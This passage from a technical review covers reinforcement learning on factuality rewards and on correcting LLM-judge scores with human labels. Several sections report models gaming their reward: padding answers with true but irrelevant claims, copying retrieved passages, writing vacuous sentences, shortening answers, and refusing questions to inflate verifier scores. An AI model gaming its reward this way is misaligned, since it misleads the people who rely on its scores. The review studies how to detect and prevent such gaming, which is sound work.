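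Averaging the two judges' scores can offset each judge's preference for its own model family, but only among families with a judge on the panel. If each judge scored its own family 6 points too high, Google's and OpenAI's models would both gain 3 points and Anthropic's would gain none. Averaging also does not remove errors that both judges make. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the two judges were wrong about the same responses, so the only evidence of the panel's diversity is that its judges come from different developers, which Kohli found to be a weak guarantee.

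Another part of the suite, on short factual questions, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its only judge. A mixed panel that included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had ranked the models in the same order. A single judge is easier to justify for these questions because it compares each answer with a known correct one.

### Choosing a held-out judge

A held-out judge is most informative when it differs from the training metric in its inputs as well as its developer. It should extract its own claims and run its own searches, and it should not have been trained on the metric's labels. The order of its steps also matters. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A factuality judge could similarly turn "Marrow was born in 1871" into a question and answer it from a fresh search before seeing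 the date. This works only if the judge can find the answer. In Zhou's programming test, the smallest judge did worse when it had to write its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

Disagreement between the reward and a held-out judge is a useful warning even without human labels. If the reward rises by 20 points and the held-out judge's score rises by 5, training has probably improved something other than accuracy. Agreement is harder to interpret, and still needs a human check when training has changed the style or content of the answers, when the claimed gain is small, or when the judge scores answers without evidence.

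That check should include claims that both judges accept, from before and after training. Suppose both accept 80% of claims before training and 88% after, but people reject 5% of the accepted claims before and 12% after. If we ignore true claims that the judges rejected, the share of true claims rose from 76% to 77.4%, which is less than a fifth of the 8-point gain in the judges' acceptance rate.

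## Reinforcement learning on factuality scores, 2025–2026

Tian and colleagues trained FactTune on pairs of answers that one model had written before any factuality training. Starting in 2025, several groups instead used factuality scores as the reward in GRPO, which required faster scoring. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Meta researchers cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by processing sentences, searches and claims in parallel.

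### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

GRPO is a harder test of a metric than DPO because the model's answers change during training, while DPO's pairs are fixed. The number of answers does not explain the difference, since the Meta team's GRPO run scored only 4 answers to each of about 4,000 prompts (about 16,000 in all), while its DPO pairs were chosen from 10 per prompt (about 40,000).

GRPO can reinforce padding that the metric rewards only when a group contains both padded and unpadded answers. If 5% of a model's answers are padded, a group of four has a 19% chance of containing both kinds. At 30%, the chance is 75%. Padding therefore spreads faster as it becomes more common, and the metric is soon applied to heavily padded text that no validation study included.

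Three papers each trained the same model with both methods, using the same score for both. Like the Meta team, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* used FActScore. In the table, the win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from before factuality training. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model rates answers to general requests.

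| Paper | Model | Gain in factual precision, DPO / GRPO | Rating of whole answers, DPO / GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* | Distilled Qwen, 14B | 4.3 / 8.9 points | Win rate 47.2% / 29.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8.5 / 21.3 points | AlpacaEval down 1.7 / 12.5 points |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.8 / 24.7 points | Win rate 37.8% / 43.5% |

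In the first two papers, GRPO raised the score at least twice as much as DPO but damaged the answers far more. In the third, the two methods raised the score by similar amounts and DPO did more damage, so fixed preference pairs do not always prevent this damage. The Meta team had even restricted its pairs to answers of similar length so that DPO would not train the model to favor shorter answers.

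### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The Meta team found in early experiments that VeriScore alone was a poor reward. One model, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

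The team therefore designed a reward with three parts. If VeriScore finds F supported claims among T in total,

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × win

The first part is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second part rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, where "win" is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the second and third parts. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

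The table shows average results over six benchmarks as the team switched parts on and off. GPT-4o judged the win rate.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
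| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Judged by precision and number of supported claims, the model in the third row is better than the two above it, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The team inspected the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

The claim counts support the same conclusion. Adding the detail reward to the precision reward increased supported claims by 8.3 per answer and unsupported claims by only 0.4, so about 95% of the net addition was supported. That share is suspiciously high for a model with an average precision of 70%. When the relevance reward was also present, adding the detail reward increased supported claims by 3.8 and unsupported claims by 2.0. About 66% of that addition was supported, close to the model's usual rate,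 as expected if it was attempting more facts of the same difficulty.

The formula may also explain why the problem returned in the last row. Suppose an answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 wins its comparison, but would lose it if 10 true but irrelevant claims were added. Adding them raises the precision part from 20/31 to 30/41, a gain of 0.087, and lowers the relevance part by 0.1. The detail part rises by 0.004 if λ is 0.01 and by 0.039 if λ is 0.1, so padding lowers the total reward by 0.01 in the first case and raises it by 0.03 in the second.

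The team used different evaluators for training and testing. In training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified the claims, and Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance. For testing, they used the original VeriScore, with its own small extractor and verifier, and had GPT-4o compare the answers. They describe this as partial evidence that the model had not overfitted to one VeriScore judge. But both versions of VeriScore define precision the same way, and neither checks relevance. The test version gave its highest precision to the model with the lowest win rate, so changing the models inside a metric does not correct a fault in its definition. The padding showed up only in the GPT-4o comparison, which measured something different.

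No people checked the results. The paper lists this as a limitation and attributes it to cost, citing the 2023 estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost $800, or somewhat more because these answers are longer than the 2023 biographies. Amatya and colleagues later retrained a model with this training method.

### How a support score rewards copying

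A model can easily produce supported text by adding filler or, when it has documents, by copying from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question from retrieved passages. The reward is the share of the answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classifies as supported by the passages.

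Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. They call any other sentence authored. Let ρ be the copied share of an answer's sentences, s_c the share of copied sentences that the verifier supports, and s_a the same share for authored ones. The copied sentences contribute ρ s_c to the reward and the authored ones (1 − ρ) s_a, so

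R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, R rises with the copied share, ρ. With s_a = 0.80 and s_c = 0.95, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 increases R from 0.860 to 0.905, even though the model's own sentences have not improved. Without more copying, the same increase would require raising the support rate of the model's own sentences from 80% to 87.5%, which means removing three eighths of their errors.

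Authored sentences contain errors more often than copied ones, and this difference is not a quirk of one verifier. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions with known short answers, the verifier rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. On another dataset, RAGTruth, human annotators found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. As Ladhak and colleagues found in their 2021 study of summaries, copying makes text more faithful without making the writer more reliable.

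Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R. In the table, copy share is the share of an answer's words that are in copied runs. A vacuous sentence is one the verifier accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of known short answers that appear in the text. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
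|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

With plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers lost much of their content. Copying alone can't explain the whole rise, because at the rates above an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 96%. The model also learned to stop early, which left fewer chances for error. By the end, 81% of its answers contained no sentence it had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B instead filled its answers with sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward was 99.8% and its exact match was 0.5%.

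A held-out verifier would not have revealed either failure. A second version of MiniCheck, which was not used in training, rated 82.5% of the sentences Qwen wrote itself as supported before plain GRPO and 96.1% afterwards. Most of these ratings were probably correct. The trained model wrote few sentences of its own, and those were presumably easy ones.

Copying stayed at its original level under the KL penalty, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter, emptier answers. The copy penalty was proportional to the copy share and just large enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. Copying fell sharply, and the model declined 64.5% of the questions. Since the reward table still shows 92.0% support, the verifier must have accepted most of these refusals as supported statements.

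Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger KL penalty would not have solved the problem. In theory, the best model under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where β is the penalty's weight, and then rescales. At their setting of β = 0.04, an answer with R = 1.0 gains a factor of 148 over one with R = 0.8. At β = 0.4, the factor is 1.6. A larger β weakens the preference for fully supported answers but still favours them regardless of how they came to be supported. This agrees with the 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues that the penalty acts much like stopping training early.

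### Credit for single sentences

GRPO itself adds to the problem because it reinforces every sentence in an answer according to the score of the whole answer. In the starting models' answers, it would have reinforced copied sentences almost as often as authored, informative and supported ones (72.0% versus 75.5%), counting only sentences whose likelihood it would have changed.

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit or ASC, gives each sentence its own credit. A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence gets zero. Any other sentence gets between 0 and 1, depending on the verifier's confidence p:

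credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

A sentence with p = 0.5 gets 0, one with p = 0.75 gets 0.58, and one with p = 1 gets 1. ASC then compares each sentence with every sentence in all the answers to the same question.

The next table extends an example from the paper. Answer A has two good sentences and a copied one, so all three are supported. Answer B has two good sentences and an unsupported one. The numbers show how strongly each method would encourage or discourage a sentence if every good sentence got full credit.

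| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A: two authored and supported | +1 | +0.71 |
| A: one copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| B: two authored and supported | −1 | +0.71 |
| B: one unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good ones because of the other sentences they appear with. But comparing sentences is not enough by itself. When the researchers removed the tests for copied and vacuous sentences and rewarded every supported sentence, the trained models copied more than the starting models in all 20 combinations of four models and five datasets.

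With the full method, models copied less than before training in all 20 combinations. As judged by Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%. Answers also contained a median of 46% more supported sentences of this kind. The reward R, averaged over the 20 combinations, was 90.6% for ASC and 92.7% for GRPO with a KL penalty, but Gemma preferred the ASC answers in 56.4% of comparisons between the two.

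Two annotators then checked the result without knowing which model had written what. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they judged one random authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one after ASC. They found 33.2% unsupported before and 24.8% after. Three automated judges that ASC did not use in training scored the same two models on a larger set of ELI5 questions:

| Judge | Unsupported before (%) | Unsupported after (%) | Reduction (points) |
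|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, second version | 30.9 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.9 | 17.4 | 10.5 |
| AlignScore | 23.4 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| People | 33.2 | 24.8 | 8.4 |

Human annotators found 70% to 100% of the improvement that the automated judges measured, depending on the judge. The reported p-value of 0.01 implies a standard error of about 3 points for the human figure, so all four reductions are compatible with one another. The annotators were stricter than every judge, before and after training. This comparison is stronger than the one for FactTune because it has ten times as many answers per model and the annotators worked blind, but it covers only one model and one dataset.

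The annotators also compared whole answers. Across 75 pairs, they preferred ASC in 22 and the starting model in 12, and the rest were ties. This difference could be due to chance. In the comparison between ASC and GRPO with a KL penalty, they preferred ASC 28 times and GRPO 14 times.

ASC gives no credit for declining to answer, so the trained models attempted most of the questions that the starting models had rightly refused because the passages lacked the answer. On those questions, Gemma mostly rated the refusal higher, and the ASC-trained models won only 32% of comparisons.

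### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen and colleagues removed the incentive for padding in a different way. Their reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding true but trivial statements therefore cannot offset a detected error or raise the score of an answer without one. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer in one pass without splitting it into claims, which makes scoring two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

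The obvious risk is that the model learns to write short answers. If each claim is independently correct with a probability of 95%, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. When Chen and colleagues used a weak KL penalty, the model did write brief, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty's weight stopped it. The penalty worked better against brevity than against copying, perhaps because the starting model often copied sentences but rarely wrote very short answers.

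At the chosen settings, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false claims. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the models could also answer "I don't know".

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers (%) | Wrong answers on GPQA (%) | AlpacaEval |
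|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore | 53.4 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| GRPO on an LLM judge's quality rating | 65.4 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| GRPO on VeriScore | 40.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| GRPO on Binary RAR | 37.5 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

Training with VeriScore and Binary RAR as rewards reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts, but only the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell substantially. Chen and colleagues found that this model wrote more superficial, high-level text. They also tried three rewards between the two. One gave full reward if VeriScore was above 0.5, another counted the share of claims that no document contradicted, and the third used the verifier's rating from 0 to 10. All three lowered answer quality, so a yes-or-no reward isn't sufficient unless it also covers the whole answer.

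The main results rest on automatic judges, with GPT-4.1 extracting claims and a smaller version of it verifying them. GPQA is an exception because it has an answer key, which a model cannot influence. Wrong answers on GPQA fell by 21.7 points, mainly because the model declined 27.5% of the questions, while correct answers fell by only about 5 points. When forced to guess, the model was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% before training, so it had learned when to abstain while its knowledge of science barely changed. The reward alone would not have produced this balance, because "I don't know" always earns 1 and only the KL penalty keeps a model from giving that answer every time.

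A contradiction is also harder to detect than a lack of support. The documents for each prompt came from a single search, run before training and based on a reference answer, so a false claim about a subject they do not mention goes unpunished. The model could have learned to make such claims, but the evaluation counted unsupported claims, not contradicted ones, and the share of unsupported claims fell.

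An outside comparison was less favourable. *Only Say What You Know* trained several models with both rewards and scored them with VeriScore's F1.

| Model | Before training | GRPO on VeriScore | GRPO on Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward helped the two Qwen models on which Chen and colleagues had reported large improvements. The choice of F1 does not explain this, because F1 rises with precision when the number of supported claims stays the same, whatever the value of K. Differences in training are a likelier cause. *Only Say What You Know* was also testing a rival method, which gave less reason to find the best settings for these two rewards.

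### Rewards without retrieval

Searching for evidence is the slowest part of most factuality rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* moves it to a stage before training. The starting model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier checks their claims against Wikipedia. From the results, the researchers build two things:

- a checklist for each prompt, with about 11 important claims that Wikipedia supports
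- a truthfulness model, trained on supported and refuted claims, which estimates whether a claim is true without seeing any evidence

The reward combines the share of checklist items the answer covers, the share of covered items it gets right, and the average truthfulness of all its claims. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalize excessive length. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the reward takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

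The checklist limits padding because only listed facts count towards coverage. Padding can still raise the truthfulness part, which is an average over claims, because adding easy true claims raises that average just as it raises precision. The results for Qwen2.5-14B depend heavily on the balance between coverage and truthfulness. LongFact and Factory are sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers.

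| Parts of the reward | FActScore (%) | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8 | 50 by definition | 50 by definition |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Checklist and truthfulness, equal weight | 61.2 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

The model with the best FActScore lost 85% of its comparisons with the starting model on Factory. The win rates above 90% should also be read with some caution. The starting model was easy to beat because it had no chatbot training and answered by imitating ten examples. In addition, GPT-4.1, the judge, was told to consider comprehensiveness, and answers became much longer during training.

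These comparisons are the main held-out evidence in the paper. The 72-billion-parameter verifier that labelled the training claims also computed FActScore, using the same Wikipedia index. If the verifier tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the truthfulness model may have learned to reward such claims, and FActScore would count them as correct. The paper reports no human checks and presents the rise in FActScore as external confirmation, but an evaluation with a different verifier and source would have been more convincing.

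### Warning signs during training

Each failed run in these papers looked healthy by at least one measure a careful developer might have tracked. For each failure, the table lists the sign that exposed it and one that did not.

| Run | Factuality score (%) | Sign of trouble | Reassuring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detail, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 → 74.5 | Win rate 36.9% | Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 38.3 |
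| VeriScore, Qwen3-8B | 38.1 → 59.4 | AlpacaEval fell by 12.5 points | Mathematics and coding scores barely changed |
| Sentence support, Qwen3.5-9B | 87.1 → 98.9 | Copy share rose from 38.8% to 72.8% | Refusals fell from 6.1% to 0 |
| Sentence support, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 → 99.8 | Exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5% | Copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6% |
| Sentence support with copy penalty, Qwen3.5-9B | 87.1 → 92.0 | Refusals rose from 6.1% to 64.5% | Copy share fell from 38.8% to 11.8% |
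| Truthfulness only, Qwen2.5-14B | 46.8 → 69.6 | LongFact win rate 36.8% | Recall on LongFact rose slightly |

Length, copy share, vacuous sentences and refusals are easy to measure and need no human labels. Pham and colleagues raise an alarm if copy share, vacuous sentences or refusals exceed the starting model's level by more than 3 points, or if answers fall below 85% of their original length. Their three comparison methods triggered the alarm in 55 of 60 cases, and in 29 even with a margin of 10 points. ASC never triggered it. The signs also appear early. With plain GRPO, answers had shrunk by the end of the first quarter of training and the copy share had passed 70% by the halfway point, so a developer who checked only the finished model would have wasted most of the run.

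These counts miss padding with relevant-looking generalities, which makes answers longer and is neither copied nor a refusal. Two other measures can reveal it. One is the support rate of the claims that training added, which was about 95% in the padded Meta run. The other is a judge's comparison of whole answers with the starting model's, but the judge needs testing first. Pham and colleagues tried three sets of instructions on answers from untrained models. With the set they chose, Gemma preferred an intact answer to one with a planted error 99.3% of the time and a padded answer to the original only 15.5% of the time. It picked copied and reworded versions of the same content almost equally often. A second judge, from Mistral, preferred the copied version in 62.9% of pairs, so it would have been a poor choice for detecting copying.

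Exact match on questions with known answers is the hardest of these measures to game. It fell in every run that Pham and colleagues trained on the support score, including the runs with penalties. However, it does not assess the rest of a long answer, and few open-ended questions have an answer key.

Once the reward included a copy penalty, a low copy share no longer indicated that the model was writing well. ASC also tests for copying, so Pham and colleagues checked whether models had learned to stay just under its threshold of 50% copied words. The proportion of authored sentences with a copy share between 40% and 50% fell from 11.3% before training to 9.2% after. They also found fewer close paraphrases, which the test does not count as copying, in 17 of the 20 combinations.

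## Correcting a score with a small human-labelled sample

Warning signs and held-out judges can show that a score has become unreliable, but not how far off it is. To estimate this, researchers can have people label a small random sample of the same text, calculate the metric's average error on that sample, and subtract it from the score on the full set. Most validation studies collect suitable labels but use them only to report agreement.

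*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) is an early attempt at such a correction. ROUGE scores correlated well with human judgements when averaged over whole systems, but the correlation was only 0.31 for individual answers from one question-answering system. The paper also describes a summarization competition in which developers tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, but the human ratings hardly improved.

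In their method, the metric scores every output and people judge a random sample. If the metric rates the sampled outputs higher than the rest, the sample is probably better than average, so the estimate moves down:

estimate = average human score in the sample − α × (average metric score in the sample − average metric score overall)

The weight α depends on how closely the metric follows human judgements, so a useless metric gets a weight near zero and does not make the estimate worse. The estimate is essentially unbiased however poor the metric is, and Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method has a lower worst-case variance.

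The savings were small. With about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers, the method reduced the number of labels needed for a given precision by only 7% to 13%. Weak metrics were one cause and noisy raters the other. If ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgement, and γ is the variance due to rater noise divided by the true variance between outputs, the method stretches each label by a factor of

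(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

For ratings of overall summary quality, γ was 1.0, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the number of labels needed. Asking people to edit a summary until it was good, and measuring how much they changed, reduced γ to about a third.

### Correcting for known error rates

For yes-or-no labels, sensitivity and specificity determine how far the reported share of supported claims is from the true one. Solving that equation for the true share gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges:

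true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to an invented model before and after training on a factuality score.

| | Reported share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.667 |
| After training, old error rates | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.867 |
| After training, new error rates | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.778 |

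The reported gain is 15 points. Correcting it with the old error rates raises it to 20 points, but if specificity has fallen to 0.50 on the new outputs, the real gain is 11. In that case, the outdated correction gives an estimate further from the real gain than no correction does. If specificity has fallen to 0.35, the model has not improved at all.

A fall of this size occurred in Zhou's experiment with mathematics answers, where the specificity of the judge used in training fell from 0.35 to 0.09. Anyone who corrects a score after training therefore needs to measure the error rates again on the trained model's outputs.

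Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the test set, as long as the judge still makes each kind of error at the same rate. Training a model against the judge is likely to change those rates, so reusing the old ones could bias the corrected score.

Even two models that nobody trained against the judge can violate it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points.

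| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected separately for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates produced an error more than twice that of the raw scores, and the true value fell well outside the 95% interval. The last column shows estimates from prediction-powered inference, which uses labels from each model's own answers. This method got the direction right, but its estimate for biology was still 10 points too high. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's biology answers, and the paper advises doubting every estimate in such a case.

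Part of the problem is that the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, also called Youden's J, and so divides any error in the reported share by J too. In the invented example, J is 0.45 after training, so such errors more than double.

### Prediction-powered inference

The general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe does not divide by J. For an average, it works much like the 2018 method:

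estimate = metric's average on N unlabelled items + average of (human − metric) on n labelled items

Suppose a metric accepts 85% of 5,000 claims from the trained model. On another 200 claims that people have labelled, the human average is 7 points below the metric's, so the estimate is 78%. The variance and the 95% interval are

variance = variance of (human − metric) / n + variance of the metric / N

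interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √variance

With thousands of unlabelled items, the second term of the variance is tiny. The first term is small if the metric is usually right, because most differences are then zero. The method also works for scores that are not yes-or-no, such as the precision of a whole answer.

The calculation assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items are independent random draws from the same population, and that nobody used the labelled items to build the metric. Claims picked because two judges disagreed about them would violate the first assumption, as would claims from the model before training. In the invented example, using the labels from before training would give a difference of −3.3 points and an estimate of 81.7%, almost 4 points too high.

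If the metric is poor, this estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. A later version multiplies the metric by a weight λ to prevent that. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ never increases the variance. The next table gives each method's expected half-width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, on the invented model with 200 human-labelled claims and 5,000 unlabelled ones.

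| | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | ±6.5 | ±5.6 | ±4.3 |
| After training | ±5.8 | ±9.6 | ±4.9 |

After training, the error-rate correction is much less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before their correction can beat human labels alone, and even then only for models of middling accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

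### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any such method can save. For yes-or-no labels and independent random samples, they prove that no unbiased estimator can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. In other words, the largest possible saving is a share ρ² of the labels, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge. They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case, a judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

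A verifier that accepts every claim is right as often as the model that made the claims. If another verifier is no more accurate than that, it rejects at least as many true claims as false ones, so at least half of its rejections are wrong.

The GPT-5 judge of the FACTS Grounding benchmark made 115 rejections, of which 69 were false alarms, so its verdicts correlate only weakly with human labels (ρ² is about 0.12). It could therefore save at most 12% of the human labels, about as much as the metrics from 2018.

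The limit matters more as models improve. A verifier that judges 90% of claims correctly easily meets the condition for a model with 67% precision, but not for one with 95% precision. In the invented example, the verifier does not meet the condition before or after training, and the possible saving falls from 60% to 27%. Training that teaches a model to exploit the verifier also makes the verifier less useful for correcting the score.

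Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the effective number of human labels only when the best judges evaluated the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Graded verdicts helped somewhat. The limit is also higher when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could multiply that number by up to four. This may well apply to a verifier with good search results, since checking a birth date is easier than remembering it.

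The paper also explains why a high agreement rate does not remove the need for a correction. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of claims, its average score can still be 5 points too high for one model and 5 points too low for another. Without further information, the judge can reliably rank only models that are more than 10 points apart.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

Researchers deciding whether they can stop hiring people for a labelling task have no obvious cut-off for the agreement rate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the model with each person in turn. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

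Suppose Ana, Ben and the model label a claim supported, and Cleo labels it unsupported. The test first leaves out Cleo. The model matches both remaining people and Cleo matches neither, so the model wins. The test then leaves out Ana. She and the model both match Ben but not Cleo, so they tie. Leaving out Ben also gives a tie.

For each annotator, a statistical test over all the items checks whether the model does at least as well as that person, within a margin that reflects how much cheaper the model is. The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

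On SummEval, none of six models passed with a plain prompt. When Calderon and colleagues separated the four qualities SummEval measures, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency, the quality that concerns factual errors. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on the whole dataset.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is difficult when checking one long text takes an hour. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement within the original and altered panels. By default, the model passes if the rise in disagreement is clearly less than 10%. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 35.3% passed with the standard prompt and 47.3% with each model's best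 prompt. On a set of images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing either test justifies using a model as one more annotator, but it doesn't remove the model's bias from an average. With the expert margin of 0.2, a model can lose to a person on up to 20 more claims per hundred than it wins and still pass. That tolerance is large compared with a training gain of ten points. Neither test can detect a mistake that the people and the model share. A pass on the starting model's answers is also weak evidence of a pass on the trained model's answers, for the same reason that old error rates don't carry over.

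### How many labels a ten-point gain requires

Suppose training raises the true share of supported claims from p₁ = 70% to p₂ = 80%, and different claims are independent. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of human-labelled claims needed from each model is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gain² = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

A gain of five points, from 70% to 75%, would require about 1,250.

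Claims from one answer are not independent, however. If the model knows little about a person, most of its claims about that person may be wrong, and one early mistake can lead to several more. One annotator usually checks the whole answer against the same source, so a misreading can also affect several labels. The twentieth label from an answer therefore adds less information than the first label from a new answer. The standard adjustment from survey statistics multiplies the required number of claims by

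1 + (k − 1) r

where k is the number of claims labelled per answer and r is the correlation between claims in the same answer. The table uses r = 0.15. For answers with 20 claims, this roughly matches the standard deviation of 0.2 between answers assumed earlier for FactTune.

| Claims labelled per answer | Answers needed per model | Claims needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 93 | 465 |
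| 20 | 56 | 1,120 |

If annotators spend most of their time reading about each new subject, labelling every claim in 56 answers may take less time than labelling one claim in each of 290.

The human check of FactTune covered 25 answers per model, or about 500 claims if each answer had 20. By this calculation, those claims gave about as much information as 130 independent claims, and the check had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 16 points. The two gains that people measured, 17.6 and 26.4 points, were both larger, but the check could easily have missed a ten-point gain.

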